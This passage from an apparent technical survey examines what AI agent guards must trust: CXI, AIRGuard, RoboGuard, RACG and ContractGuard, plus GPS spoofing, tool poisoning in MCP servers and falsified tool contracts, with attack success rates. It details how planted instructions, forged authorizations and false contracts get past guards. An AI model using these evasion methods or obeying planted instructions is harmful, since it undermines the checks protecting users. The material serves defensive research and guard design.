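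zizmor, a tool that scans workflows for security flaws, warns that this check can pass wrongly. The field names the last account to act on the pull request, which may not be the account that wrote the code. A pull request can therefore end with a Dependabot commit and contain an attacker's code in earlier commits. Sonar, which makes code-analysis tools, similarly warns that an attacker may be able to get a trusted bot to make the change that triggers the workflow. According to Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, workflows that run AI agents have the same weakness.

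The field's value meets the tests of origin, faithful reporting and truth, because Dependabot did trigger the workflow. The condition is still wrong, because its author needed to know who wrote the code, not who triggered the workflow. An auditor can find such mistakes by writing down what each field records next to what the rule is meant to check. The repository-owner and commit-date checks below come from an analysis by GitHub Security Lab.

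| What the workflow tests | What the value records | What the rule needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The triggering account | Who set off this run | Who wrote the code |
| The repository's owner, in a workflow started by another workflow | Who owns the project running the workflow | Who owns the project the change came from |
| The date of the latest commit | A date that the committer can forge | Whether the code changed after a maintainer approved it |

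The owner check always passes in that setting, because the workflow runs from the organization's own main branch no matter who submitted the change. GitHub Security Lab found several projects that relied on this check alone, including Amazon's Karpenter provider and Cloudflare's Workers SDK. The date check has the same weakness as a file's modification time. According to the Lab, GitHub had no reliable way to tell when a commit was pushed.

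For the Dependabot check, zizmor recommends testing the account that created the pull request. This is closer to what the rule needs, though other accounts may have added commits since it was opened. GitHub Security Lab also advises against fixed lists of trusted usernames, because people lose their permissions and an attacker can claim an abandoned name. Comparing account IDs should stop reclaimed names from matching, but a former maintainer's ID would still match.

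In June 2026, GitHub added a check that depends on where code is stored rather than on an account name. Workflows triggered by the pull_request_target event have access to the project's secrets even when the pull request comes from a fork, a copy of the project that an outsider may control. By default, GitHub's standard tool for downloading code into a workflow no longer fetches a fork's pull request in these workflows (GitHub, 2026). The check doesn't cover code that a workflow downloads by other means, workflows triggered by comments, or code from an unrelated project. Developers can also turn it off with an option that has "unsafe" in its name.

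### When an attacker has the authority's key

In the GitHub examples, the answers at least came from GitHub. But an attacker who steals the key that proves a system's identity can forge answers that look just as genuine, as happened to Microsoft in 2023.

Online services often identify a user by a token, a short signed statement such as "this is Alice". An identity provider signs the token with a secret key, and the service checks the signature with the matching public key. The signing key is a root of trust because the service has nothing else to check it against.

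Attackers working for the Chinese government obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and used it to forge tokens for Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. They took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department, according to Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds*. They also compromised Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's account, according to MeriTalk. In a report dated April 2, 2024 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*), the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, found that the intrusion was preventable. The board blamed a "cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors", as quoted in Schneier (2024), *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*.

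A service that checked only the signature could not have detected the forgery, because the attackers had the real key and their forged tokens carried valid signatures.

A service could have detected that the key was the wrong one for the account. Microsoft had intended it only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the validation software let it sign tokens for government and business accounts too. The key was also seven years old, and Microsoft should already have retired it. Restricting which accounts each key can sign tokens for, and for how long, would have stopped these tokens, but it would not stop an attacker with a current key of the right kind.

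Customers' only other evidence was what the intruders did after they got in. The State Department discovered the intrusion when an alert it had written flagged unusual access in its mail logs. The alert depended on a type of log that Microsoft then sold only with its more expensive licenses, so many customers could not have run the same check. An agent's guard can similarly record what each identity does, keeping the records in a system that doesn't rely on the same key. The guard may then detect an impostor, but only after some of the impostor's actions have gone through.

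### Authority for each field

API responses often mix values from several writers, as calendar entries do, so a guard that trusts or distrusts the whole response is too coarse. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a guard called CXI that sets a separate requirement for each field of a call.

CXI treats anything an attacker can write or influence as writable context, W. Protected fields, X, are those that select, authorize or shape an action. A value from W may fill a protected field only through a typed release, D, in which trusted code checks one value and approves it for one field:

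W ↛ X unless W → D → X

Suppose Alice asks her agent to email a contractor's quote to the finance office once her manager has approved it. The agent reads the quote, which the contractor wrote, and proposes a call with a recipient, an approval state and a body. Under CXI, a suitable policy might set these requirements:

| Part of the call | What can justify it | What can't |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The finance office's entry in a directory that the policy trusts | An address in the quote |
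| Approval state | The manager's decision in a trusted approval record | The word "approved" in the quote |
| Body text | No authority needed, so it can contain the contractor's words | Not applicable |
| Sending the email at all | A single-use permission for this call | A line in the quote asking for a second copy |

The call then goes through six steps:

1. The gate converts the call into a standard form, the action manifest, which also records details such as whom the agent is acting for and which version of the policy applies.
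2. It checks each protected field. Everything that influenced the field must be allowed to do so, and at least one of those sources must authorize the specific value.
3. It checks any content that the receiving system will interpret, such as a code patch or a database command, against the exact effect that a trusted validator has approved. Ordinary body text skips this step, but text that could trigger an automatic reply or a bot does not.
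4. It finds a permission for this call to happen now.
5. It uses up that permission and receives a lease, which allows one execution.
6. It executes the call with the lease, through a route that the gate controls.

All the approvals refer to the same manifest. If the agent changes the recipient after the second step, the manifest's digest changes and the call fails. The email's body remains untrusted after the email is sent, so if the finance office's agent reads it, that agent's gate must again treat the text as writable context.

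The second step checks who influenced a choice as well as where the characters came from. Suppose the directory has two finance addresses and a sentence in the quote leads the agent to pick the wrong one. CXI rejects the address, even though it came from the directory, because the contractor influenced the choice. This requires knowing what influenced the model. When the operator runs the model, CXI can generate a protected field from a prompt that leaves out the writable text. With a hosted model, the operator can't inspect the model's internal state, so CXI controls only the text it gives the model for each field.

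Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 coding tasks. The agent completed 231 safely, and no call ran without the required authority. In 73 of the rest, the system couldn't parse the model's output; in 61, no validator had authorized the effect; and in 35, the authorized action ran but didn't complete the task. In a run on AgentDojo, CXI admitted 204 actions, and none of them executed without authorization.

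A smaller test compared CXI with simpler designs on 20 attacks. CXI stopped all 20. A design that tracked the source of each argument stopped 12, and one that set permissions for each field but kept no record of which had been used stopped 10. Santos-Grueiro warns that the simpler designs are approximations built for the comparison, and that their results don't measure how competing products perform.

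Santos-Grueiro counts an execution as unauthorized only if it lacks the authority CXI requires, so a wrong address in the directory would not raise these zero counts, and Agenra's proof doesn't cover one either. The design explicitly assumes that the approval state is correct. It also trusts the policy, the tracking of influences, the code that makes typed releases, the checks on evidence, the tools and the host software.

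Writing the policy is a large task. The 24 tools and other endpoints in the evaluation had 149 fields, of which 85 were protected. A first audit of the policies found 18 problems, half of them severe. The problems included approvals written in ordinary prose and releases that could fill any field.

Typed releases also limit what a false calendar entry can do, though they don't detect that it is false. A release can carry narrow values such as a meeting's start and end times. The validator might check that these form a valid interval within working hours, but a false booking can pass that check. Even then, the false times in that release could not change which device is chosen or mark a door as approved for unlocking.

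### Separating information from authority

Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AIRGuard*, make a similar separation for whole actions. Their guard labels each source of information with a level of trust, but a high level doesn't let the source grant permissions. A separate record lists who issued the agent's authority, who received it, which targets and actions it covers, and when it expires. Only a trusted issuer can create this record, and a web page or tool output never counts as one. Later steps in a task may narrow the authority but not widen it.

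If a document describes an outside web address as an audit service, the agent must not send reports there unless the user or a trusted policy has allowed it, even if the description is true. The same applies to a system API. A company directory may be the best source for an employee's address, but a listing there doesn't give the agent permission to email that employee.

CXI decides whether each argument has authority, while AIRGuard considers the type of action, its target and its expected effect. AIRGuard also estimates the risk of sensitive actions and can ask the user, isolate the action or block it if the risk is high. It doesn't permit an action that nobody authorized, even if the estimated risk is low.

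Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on AgentTrap, a benchmark of attacks through add-on skills and helper files, and on DTAP-150, which has office and technical tasks. On AgentTrap, AIRGuard reduced the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 36.3% to 5.5%. On DTAP-150, it reduced the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 18% to 6%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 94% to 76%. For GPT-5.4-mini, the full guard reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 4%, while putting the same policy in the prompt without enforcing it reduced the rate only to 17%.

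The separation seems weakest where AIRGuard has to determine whether an action would enable an attack. With two GPT models on AgentTrap, 17 attacks got past AIRGuard, and in 11 of them it failed to detect that the decisive action would enable the attack. Security depends heavily on this check when the agent has authority for a broad kind of action, such as running a script.

Neither design would likely stop the wrong lamp commands in the Airlock experiment. The agents were authorized to control the lamps, and the calendar was a legitimate source for the schedule. To find the error, a guard would need evidence from outside the calendar, such as a reply from the meeting's organizer or a sensor showing that the room was empty.

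## Checking sensors and models of the surroundings

A sensor can report that a room is empty even if the calendar shows a meeting there, which gives a guard evidence that doesn't depend on what someone typed. But the guard reads only a recorded value, such as "room occupied: no". Hardware and software produce that value from light, sound or radio waves, and an error at any step can make it wrong.

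### From a physical signal to a context value

Gong and colleagues' example policies for CSAgent include rules for a smart door lock. The agent may unlock the door for a returning user if the user is moving toward the door and all security systems are operational. To admit a regular visitor, the agent needs a time-limited permission that matches a preset schedule, and a detector must have found the expected visitor at the door.

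No device measures "the user is moving toward the door" directly. Suppose a camera over Alice's porch supplies the value.

| Stage | At Alice's door | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Light reaches the camera | The light comes from a picture of Alice |
| Sensor | The camera turns light into pixels | Glare or a laser blinds it |
| Driver | Software delivers the image | Interference corrupts the data, or an old image arrives again |
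| Interpretation | A vision model identifies the person and estimates their direction | The model mistakes a stranger for Alice |
| Recorded fact | "User approaching: yes" enters the context vector | The value stays there after Alice has walked away |

Attackers have interfered with several of these stages in experiments. *Security of Internet of Agents* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes sound that makes a drone's gyroscope vibrate, tags that distort what a radar detects, and electromagnetic interference that corrupts data between a motion sensor and the control unit. None of these attacks requires an account or a password, so the inventory's list of people who can influence a sensor value includes anyone who can get a suitable signal to the sensor.

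Models can misinterpret sensor data even without an attacker. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that vision-language models remain unreliable in conditions unlike their training data. They detect objects that aren't there, misjudge where things are, and give confidence scores that don't match their accuracy. A guard that accepts only high-confidence readings therefore also depends on how well those scores match the model's accuracy.

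If the vision model mistakes a stranger for Alice, that error alone can open the door. The security systems are working, so the other condition is true, and the guard correctly finds that both rules are satisfied. CSAgent's theorem still holds, because it defines safety by the recorded values. The visitor rule limits the damage a little, since a stranger mistaken for the cleaner gets in only during the cleaner's hours.

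Gong and colleagues classify sensor information as "hot", which means that CSAgent updates it before every check. This keeps out old values, but running the same model on the same stranger again may well repeat the mistake. Their list of five sources has no entry for sensors, so a developer would probably file the camera's output under "system API". An auditor should trace each value with that label to see whether it began as a physical measurement.

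### RoboGuard and its map

A robot's guard may need a whole map instead of a single reading. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present RoboGuard, which checks plans that a language model writes for a robot. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the designer supplies safety rules in English and a description of the robot's functions. In the experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas.
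2. As the robot moves, its mapping software supplies a graph of regions and objects. Links show which regions connect and from where the robot can reach each object.
3. A second language model, the root-of-trust model, reads the rules and the map, but never the user's prompt. It reasons step by step and writes one formal constraint for each rule.
4. A conventional program translates the proposed plan into the same notation and tests it against the constraints. If the plan passes, the robot follows it. If not, the program substitutes behavior that satisfies the constraints.

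The notation is linear temporal logic, which expresses statements about sequences of events, such as "never enter region 2". The combined constraint is

φ_safe = φ⁽¹⁾ ∧ φ⁽²⁾ ∧ … ∧ φ⁽ⁿ⁾

where φ⁽ⁱ⁾ comes from the i-th rule and ∧ means "and". The building blocks of these constraints are actions applied to items on the map. With two regions and one function, goto, they are goto(region_1) and goto(region_2). The constraints therefore can't mention a person or place that is missing from the map.

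Ravichandran and colleagues prove that, whatever the planner proposed, the last step always yields a plan that is safe "as determined by the safety specifications". The theorem guarantees that the plan satisfies the constraints that the model derives from the map. The people near the robot need the plan to satisfy the constraints that a careful designer would write for the actual surroundings. The two sets of constraints can differ because the model writes poor constraints from a good map, or because the map is wrong.

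The experiments mostly measured the quality of the constraints. The researchers phrased seven harmful behaviors, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person, in ten ways each and ran the 70 requests in three kinds of simulated environment. When an automated attack optimized the prompts to get past the planner's own refusals, the unguarded robot accepted 92.3% of the harmful tasks. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, and the robot still completed every safe task. Most remaining failures involved complicated constraints or objects with two uses, such as a hammer that could serve as a weapon. In the office environments, removing the step-by-step reasoning raised attack success from 4.3% to 12.8%.

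An attacker who could see the map and the guard's internal constraints succeeded 5.2% of the time. But every attack changed the prompt, and none falsified the map. The researchers generated the maps for the simulations by adding and removing regions and objects, so these tests could hardly reveal a mapping error.

They also tested a real wheeled robot that built its own map with a camera and a laser scanner. RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful tasks. In one, the robot had to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraint and let the robot explore. Once the mapping software added a person, RoboGuard wrote a constraint and prevented the collision. If the software had mislabeled the person as a coat rack, RoboGuard might not have written that constraint, and the theorem would still have been true.

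The first limitation Ravichandran and colleagues list is that their approach needs an accurate map. They write that a severely compromised map would cause safety failures and that preventing this requires separate safeguards for perception. They also expect larger maps and longer rule lists to strain the root-of-trust model, and note that temporal logic may be unsuitable where safety depends on physical dynamics.

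The map could also weaken the shielding, because the root-of-trust model receives it as text. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) surveys attacks in which a robot's model treats writing in its surroundings as an instruction. If the mapping software copied the words on a sign into an object's label, they would reach the root-of-trust model, which is supposed to be shielded from attackers. Restricting labels to a fixed list would remove most of this risk.

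Some guards also predict what will happen if the robot acts. Liu and colleagues describe a case where a sticker on a glass door confuses a nearby robot's vision. The predictor starts from a scene without a door, finds no obstacle in the next three seconds and approves the movement. In their words, "the monitor is intact, but the state it certifies is not". A predictor can also be wrong when it starts from a correct scene, for instance because the floor is more slippery than in its training data.

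### A yacht that followed false GPS signals

In 2013, Bhatti and Humphreys sent counterfeit GPS signals to a 65-meter yacht, the *White Rose of Drachs*, in the Mediterranean at the invitation of those aboard (*Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*). A GPS receiver calculates its position from satellite signals. The yacht's receivers were working, but they accepted the counterfeits because civil GPS signals were unencrypted and had no authentication.

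The false position drifted slowly sideways, as if a current were pushing the yacht off course. The captain steered to correct the drift and kept the displayed position within 200 meters of the planned line. Each correction moved the yacht itself farther from that line, until it was about 700 meters away. A guard that enforced a 200-meter limit based on the displayed position would not have triggered. The navigation equipment raised no alarm, according to UT News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea*.

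Bhatti and Humphreys knew of no confirmed malicious attack of this kind when they wrote their paper, but that has changed. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026) analyzed position broadcasts from over 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025 and found 31 persistent trouble spots, at least 22 of which showed strong evidence of GPS spoofing.

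The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025. Raymaker and colleagues attribute the grounding to spoofing that had begun months earlier. Several other analysts blamed spoofing, but Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* noted that the ship's owner had not publicly confirmed this.

### Smart homes that misread a scene

A home agent can also fail when its sensors work perfectly. If a character on television says "unlock the door", the microphone records the words accurately, but the agent is wrong if it concludes that Alice asked it to unlock the door.

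For *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) filmed such situations in a home. Their clips include conversations between people, commands on a screen, a yoga pose that resembles a fall, and a staged fall that should trigger an alert. For each clip, a system had to choose whether to carry out a proposed device action, block it or ask the user. Carrying out the action was correct in 3 of the 17 clips.

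| System | Wrong actions, of 14 | Correct actions, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional detectors for wake words, poses and screen text | 14 | 3 |
| Vision-language model | 0 or 1, depending on the prompt | 0 |
| The same model with speech transcripts | 4 | 0 |
| Model that processes sound and video together | 0 or 1, depending on the prompt | 0 |
| Several model calls with specialized roles | 0 | 0 |
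| A model judging between two others' decisions | 1 | 1 |

The specialized roles had the highest accuracy, 82.4%, because they blocked everything. All nine model configurations missed the fall. Adding transcripts made the vision model less safe, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noise in the transcripts. The model that processed sound and video together usually asked the user, but it changed its decision on 16 of the 17 clips when the researchers repeated the test.

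Seventeen clips are too few to give reliable rates. The detector results are also estimates of what a typical detector would do, because the researchers didn't run one. Still, the consistent failure on the fall suggests that blocking isn't always the safe choice. Blocking an unlock request usually just inconveniences Alice, but blocking a fall alert can leave her without help.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a motion sensor or radar should detect possible falls and a model should then filter out false alarms. Their results show a danger in this, because a model that rejected the real fall would also suppress a correct alarm. It would be safer to let the model delay the alert briefly while the system asks Alice whether she is all right, and to send the alert if she doesn't answer.

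### How many false sensors a guard can tolerate

Wang and colleagues recommend physical shielding, redundant sensors and combining data from different kinds of sensor. Redundancy helps because a guard can compare readings. Suppose three thermometers in a room read 21, 22 and 60 degrees, and the 60 is false. The average is about 34, but the median, the middle value, is 22, so the false reading does little harm. The median stops helping if two of the three thermometers falsely read 60, because it is then 60 as well.

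More generally, if at most m of 2m + 1 sensors measuring the same quantity are false, at least m + 1 are honest. The median can't be higher than every honest reading, because at least m + 1 readings would then lie below it and only m can. By the same reasoning, it can't be lower than all of them. An attacker who controls a minority of the sensors can therefore move the median only within the range of the honest readings.

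An attacker who controls half the sensors can make the truth impossible to recover. Suppose two thermometers in a room read 22 degrees and two read 60. Either pair could be the false one, and the readings would be the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can determine the real temperature. An attacker who controls more than half the sensors can also make a majority vote produce the false value.

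Secure state estimation, which tries to recover a system's true condition from partly false measurements, extends this to systems that change over time. Recovery is impossible in general once an attacker controls half or more of the sensors. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) says that methods that return a single estimate rely on the "fundamental assumption" that fewer than half of the sensors are compromised.

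Extra knowledge can sometimes help determine which sensors to trust. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents methods that can recover the state under certain conditions even when more than half the sensors are false. The tolerable number can also be much smaller than half. For example, if only one of ten sensors measures whether a door is open, an attacker can falsify that information by compromising that sensor alone. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) guarantees recovery below a threshold that depends on the system.

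A guard can also consider several possible states. The set-based method returns a set of states that includes the true one, provided that at least one sensor is uncompromised and the uncompromised sensors provide enough information. With readings of 22, 60 and 60, a guard could consider both 22 and 60 possible and allow an action only if it satisfies the rules at both temperatures. This would block more harmless actions, but two false readings could no longer cause the guard to approve a forbidden action.

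All these limits are on the number of false sensors, not the number of attacks, and one false signal can corrupt the readings of every sensor of the same kind. The yacht had two GPS antennas, and the counterfeit signals reached both. An auditor applying these limits should therefore count all the GPS receivers on a ship as one sensor.

Redundancy also fails if nothing compares the readings. In 2022, one of three GPS units on the cargo ship *Rosco Poplar* malfunctioned near the Great Barrier Reef, and all the navigational equipment displayed its false position. The ship came within 200 meters of a reef it would normally pass at about 1,500 meters, according to gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction*. The pilot turned away after noticing that a navigation light showed red. ATSB's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near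 grounding in Great Barrier Reef* reports that a traffic operator on shore had received a grounding alert but judged it an error.

### What plausibility checks miss

In a plausibility check, the guard tests whether a reading is consistent with physics or other instruments. Raymaker and colleagues found spoofing by looking for many ships in one area that appeared to make impossible movements together. Large jumps are easy to catch, but an attacker who knows about the check can keep each change small enough to look normal.

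Bhatti and Humphreys worked out how well such a check could protect a ship. Their detector predicts the ship's position from its compass and speed, allowing for wind and current, and raises an alarm if the GPS position is too far from the prediction. The false drift between comparisons is too small to stand out if they are very frequent, but an attacker has time to lead the ship into danger between them if they are rare. They chose the interval that minimized the worst-case chance of the ship reaching danger undetected.

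Even then, the protection depended on how much room the ship had. With about one false alarm a month, a worst-case attack had a 67% chance of moving the ship 3 kilometers off course undetected. The chance was above 90% for distances of 400 meters or less and close to zero for 7 kilometers or more. The check is useful in open water but weak near a harbor. On the yacht's data, the detector missed the slow drift but usually caught the faster one that followed.

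The designer of a guard faces the same tradeoff. Checking whether Alice could have traveled from her office to her porch in two minutes would catch a crudely faked location, but not one that followed her usual route at her usual time. Comparing different kinds of evidence makes the attack harder. For example, the door could also require a cryptographic key on Alice's phone, so someone who deceived the camera would still need the phone.

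### What a signature on a reading proves

Some sensors can sign their readings, as an identity provider signs a token. The signature protects against interference in the wiring and malicious software that rewrites the data. If each signed reading also includes a timestamp or a counter, the guard can reject old readings.

A signature protects a value only from the moment the sensor signs it. The yacht's GPS receivers calculated the false position from counterfeit signals, so if they had signed it with their real keys, every signature would have been valid. Signing later protects even less. If the vision software signs "Alice is approaching", the signature proves only that the software reached this conclusion, and the person could still be a stranger.

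GPS satellites could authenticate their signals, which would stop a simple counterfeit. An attacker could still mislead a receiver by delaying a genuine signal, because the receiver calculates its position from when signals arrive. Most sensors can't rely on authentication at the source because they measure physical conditions that nobody can sign, such as the warmth of a room or the light from a person walking up to a door.

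## Checking tool descriptions, contracts and learned policies

When a guard applies its rules, it also relies on statements about the tools it controls, such as what the email tool does and whether using it requires approval. These statements come from a developer or a language model, not a sensor. The rules may come from an administrator, a policy generator, or software that learns from past attacks. Anyone who can change the statements or the rules can change the guard's decisions without altering the user's request, the calendar or the camera.

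### Who writes a tool's description

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A program called an MCP server offers tools, and its developer writes a description of each one. The agent's software copies these descriptions into the model's context to guide when the model uses each tool. In tool poisoning, the description contains hidden instructions that manipulate the model. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a study of how MCP servers change between versions, also describes "rug pulls", in which a server changes its behavior after gaining users' trust.

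Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, examined 1,899 open-source servers in June 2025 and reported potential tool poisoning in 5.5% of the 73 they successfully scanned for it. The poisoning scanner needed each server installed and running with its credentials, so they tried it on a sample of 83. The 5.5% amounts to four servers, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 13%. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review of 39 papers, repeats the 5.5% next to the total of 1,899 without mentioning the sample.

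*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) used a different scanner on four registries and found suspicious tool metadata in only 18 servers, less than 0.1% of the entries in each registry. The developers of five of these servers seemed careless rather than malicious, because they had told the model to call other tools without realizing this could cause wrong calls. The two results differ so much that neither figure is a good guide to the servers a particular agent uses.

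A tool with a clean description can still be unsafe. The scanner that Hasan and colleagues used reads descriptions but not source code. It missed a server that needed access to the whole disk to read the user's notes, and another whose configuration automatically approved sensitive operations.

### Tool contracts and the two gates

Some guards work from a tool contract, which is a machine-readable statement of what a tool needs, what it does, how risky it is and what permission it requires. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, write the contract of tool i as

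tᵢ = (dᵢ, Rᵢ, Eᵢ, cᵢ, ρᵢ, αᵢ)

| Field | Meaning | Example for a tool that sends email |
|---|---|---|
| dᵢ | Description in ordinary language | "Sends an email" |
| Rᵢ | Preconditions, the facts that must hold before the tool can run | A draft exists |
| Eᵢ | Effects, the facts that hold after it runs | The email is sent |
| cᵢ | Cost of using the tool | 1 |
| ρᵢ | Risk level: low, medium or high | High |
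| αᵢ | Authorizations the tool needs | The recipient is confirmed |

Their guard, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), uses contracts to decide which tools the agent can see. Most guards wait for the agent to propose a call and then judge it. RACG hides a dangerous tool until the task needs it, so the agent has no such call to make. At each step it does the following:

1. It compares the state, meaning the facts established so far, with the goal. If the goal is already met, it shows no tools.
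2. It searches for the chain of tools with the lowest score that leads from the state to the goal.
3. It takes the first tool in that chain that can run now. This is the causal gate, and a tool outside the chain gets no further.
4. If the tool's risk is medium or high, it checks that the state contains every authorization the tool needs. This is the admissibility gate.
5. If an authorization is missing, it shows the lowest-risk trusted tool that can supply it. If no such tool exists, RACG fails closed: it shows no risky tool and asks for outside help.

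The score of a chain π is

score(π) = Σ cᵢ + λ Σ risk(ρᵢ)

where both sums run over the tools in the chain. Low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4, and the operator sets λ higher to make the search avoid risky tools more strongly.

Suppose Alice asks her agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget. The chain of steps is search, read, draft and send, and the sending tool becomes available only at the last step, once the recipient is confirmed. If Alice asks only for a summary, the chain doesn't include sending, so an instruction hidden in Dana's email to forward the thread fails even if the model tries to follow it.

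Iyer and Babu tested this with a program that follows every planted instruction whose tool is visible to it. Across 240 attacks, the success rate was 100% with all tools visible, 25% with a causal gate that ignored risk, and 0% with RACG. Attacks on seven hosted language models succeeded at the same rates under the two gates. The 25% is weak evidence about real attacks, because it is the share of test tasks (20 of 80) that the researchers built with a dangerous shortcut.

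When the attacks could also write a false authorization into the state, RACG's rate rose from 0% to 25%. The researchers had assumed that attackers couldn't modify the contracts themselves.

### What a false contract can do

In June, Iyer and Babu (2026) dropped that assumption in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*. They argue that hiding tools moves the need for trust into the contracts rather than removing it. In their threat model, the attacker can falsify any contract field or make a tool do something its contract doesn't declare, but can't change the gate or the agent.

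When Alice wants only a summary, the sending tool isn't in the chain, so it never reaches the gate that reads the risk label. An attacker therefore gains nothing by relabeling the tool as low risk or deleting its authorization requirement.

Falsifying the tool's preconditions and effects works much better. If the contract lists the sending tool as able to run immediately and produce the summary, the search selects a one-step chain, which defeats the causal gate. In the scripted version of the attack, the contract also gives the tool a low risk level, which gets it through the admissibility gate. Raising λ doesn't help, since the attack succeeded at every setting tested, from 0 to 100.

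They also falsified the fields separately, with no defense in place, and averaged the results over eight high-risk tools.

| Falsified field | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Effects and preconditions together | 1.00 |
| Risk level alone | 0.25 |
| Authorization alone | 0.25 |
| Effects alone | 0.00 |
| Preconditions alone | 0.00 |

The 0.25 for the risk level may be consistent with another result in the same paper, where relabeling alone never succeeded in 24 trials, because those trials targeted tools outside the chain. According to the paper, relabeling could succeed when the honest chain already contains the tool, since the admissibility gate is then the only obstacle. The average over eight tools would be 0.25 if relabeling always worked on two such tools and never on the other six, though the paper doesn't break the figure down. The same reasoning applies to the authorization field.

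The paper also doesn't explain how the tool passed the admissibility gate when only its effects and preconditions were false and its risk label was accurate. The main finding doesn't depend on this, because the scripted attack, which also changed the label, succeeded on all eight tools.

Iyer and Babu conclude that defenders should concentrate on effects and preconditions, which makes sense when a task doesn't need the dangerous tool. When the task does need it, as when an email agent sends email, only the contract's risk level and authorization field still limit its use. An auditor should therefore find out who can edit each of the four fields.

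### Three defenses and what each leaves open

ContractGuard, the defense in the same paper, checks contracts before RACG reads them. It relies on a reference record, which is a signed copy of the correct contract for each known tool, and adds three checks.

| Check | What ContractGuard does | Attack it stops | Attack it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance | Replaces a contract from an untrusted signer with the reference copy, or drops the tool if it is unknown | A false contract signed by the attacker | A contract from a trusted signer that claims the tool can grant an authorization it has no right to grant |
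| Typed contract attestation | Compares preconditions, effects, risk and authorizations with the reference copy and restores any that differ | False fields under a trusted signature | A tool with an accurate contract that produces an undeclared authorization when it runs |
| Runtime effect verification | Compares what the tool produced with its declared effects and discards the rest | Undeclared authorizations entering the state | Harm the tool has already done by the time the check runs |

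In the scripted tests, each attack succeeded every time until the researchers added the check designed for it, and never afterwards. An attack that combined a false claim in the contract with an undeclared effect at runtime always succeeded until all three checks were in place. On this evidence, deploying only one or two of the checks would be a mistake, since an attacker can choose an attack that those checks don't stop.

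A stronger test let the attacker choose freely. For each high-risk tool, a program could combine seven choices: who signs the contract, whether to falsify each of its four main fields, whether and how another tool forges an authorization, and when the planted instruction arrives. Six of these have two options and one has four, which gives

2⁶ × 4 = 256

configurations per tool. With no defense, or with only the first one or two checks, the search found a successful attack on seven of the eight tools. With all three checks it found none.

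The eighth tool transfers money. On its test task, the agent could obtain the authorization legitimately, so RACG made the tool available even without a false contract. The researchers subtracted this baseline, which left nothing for the attack to add. The tool's zero in this column therefore doesn't mean that it was safe from planted instructions. The search also stopped early on this tool, so it was exhaustive only for the other seven.

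The search exposed a flaw in an earlier version of ContractGuard, whose second check looked only for authorizations that a tool had no right to grant. The program could keep a trusted signature and delete the dangerous tool's own authorization requirement, and this check would not detect the deletion. Iyer and Babu then extended the check to all four fields.

They repeated two of the attacks on six hosted models: Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B, and Amazon's Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite. Without ContractGuard, the false shortcut succeeded in all 24 trials on every model. The undeclared effect succeeded on seven of the eight tools, again because of the baseline for money transfers. With all three checks, neither attack succeeded on any model. Models usually differ much more in how well they resist prompt injection. One likely reason for the uniform results is that RACG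 shows the agent only the next tool in the chain, which leaves the model little else to call.

The main benchmark is symbolic. Its state is a set of named facts, its tools return prepared outputs, and no email is actually sent. This made an exhaustive search possible, but the zero result covers only attacks that the 256 configurations can express. When contracts were accurate, ContractGuard dropped no tools and every task still succeeded. The benchmark doesn't measure how long signing and checking would take in a real system.

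The benchmark also can't show the drawback of checking effects after a tool has run. Its tools can do harm only by adding a fact to the state, and ContractGuard can discard that fact. A real tool may have deleted a file before the check runs. Iyer and Babu recommend pairing the runtime check with an earlier safeguard, such as a dry run, a sandbox or human confirmation.

### Where the root of trust moves

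ContractGuard's result of zero holds only while the reference record is uncorrupted. If an attacker replaces an entry in the record, ContractGuard will treat the accurate contract as false and overwrite it with the attacker's values. Iyer and Babu say that the system then provides no defense, and they compare the record to the certificate authorities that web browsers rely on to identify sites.

Adding another check of this kind would not remove the problem, because a guard checks a statement by comparing it with something it already accepts. ContractGuard compares a contract with the record, which it accepts because the record is signed. A designer could add a second record to check the first, or have a person test each tool before signing its entry, but the guard would then depend on the second record or on that person. The last item in any such chain of comparisons is the root of trust.

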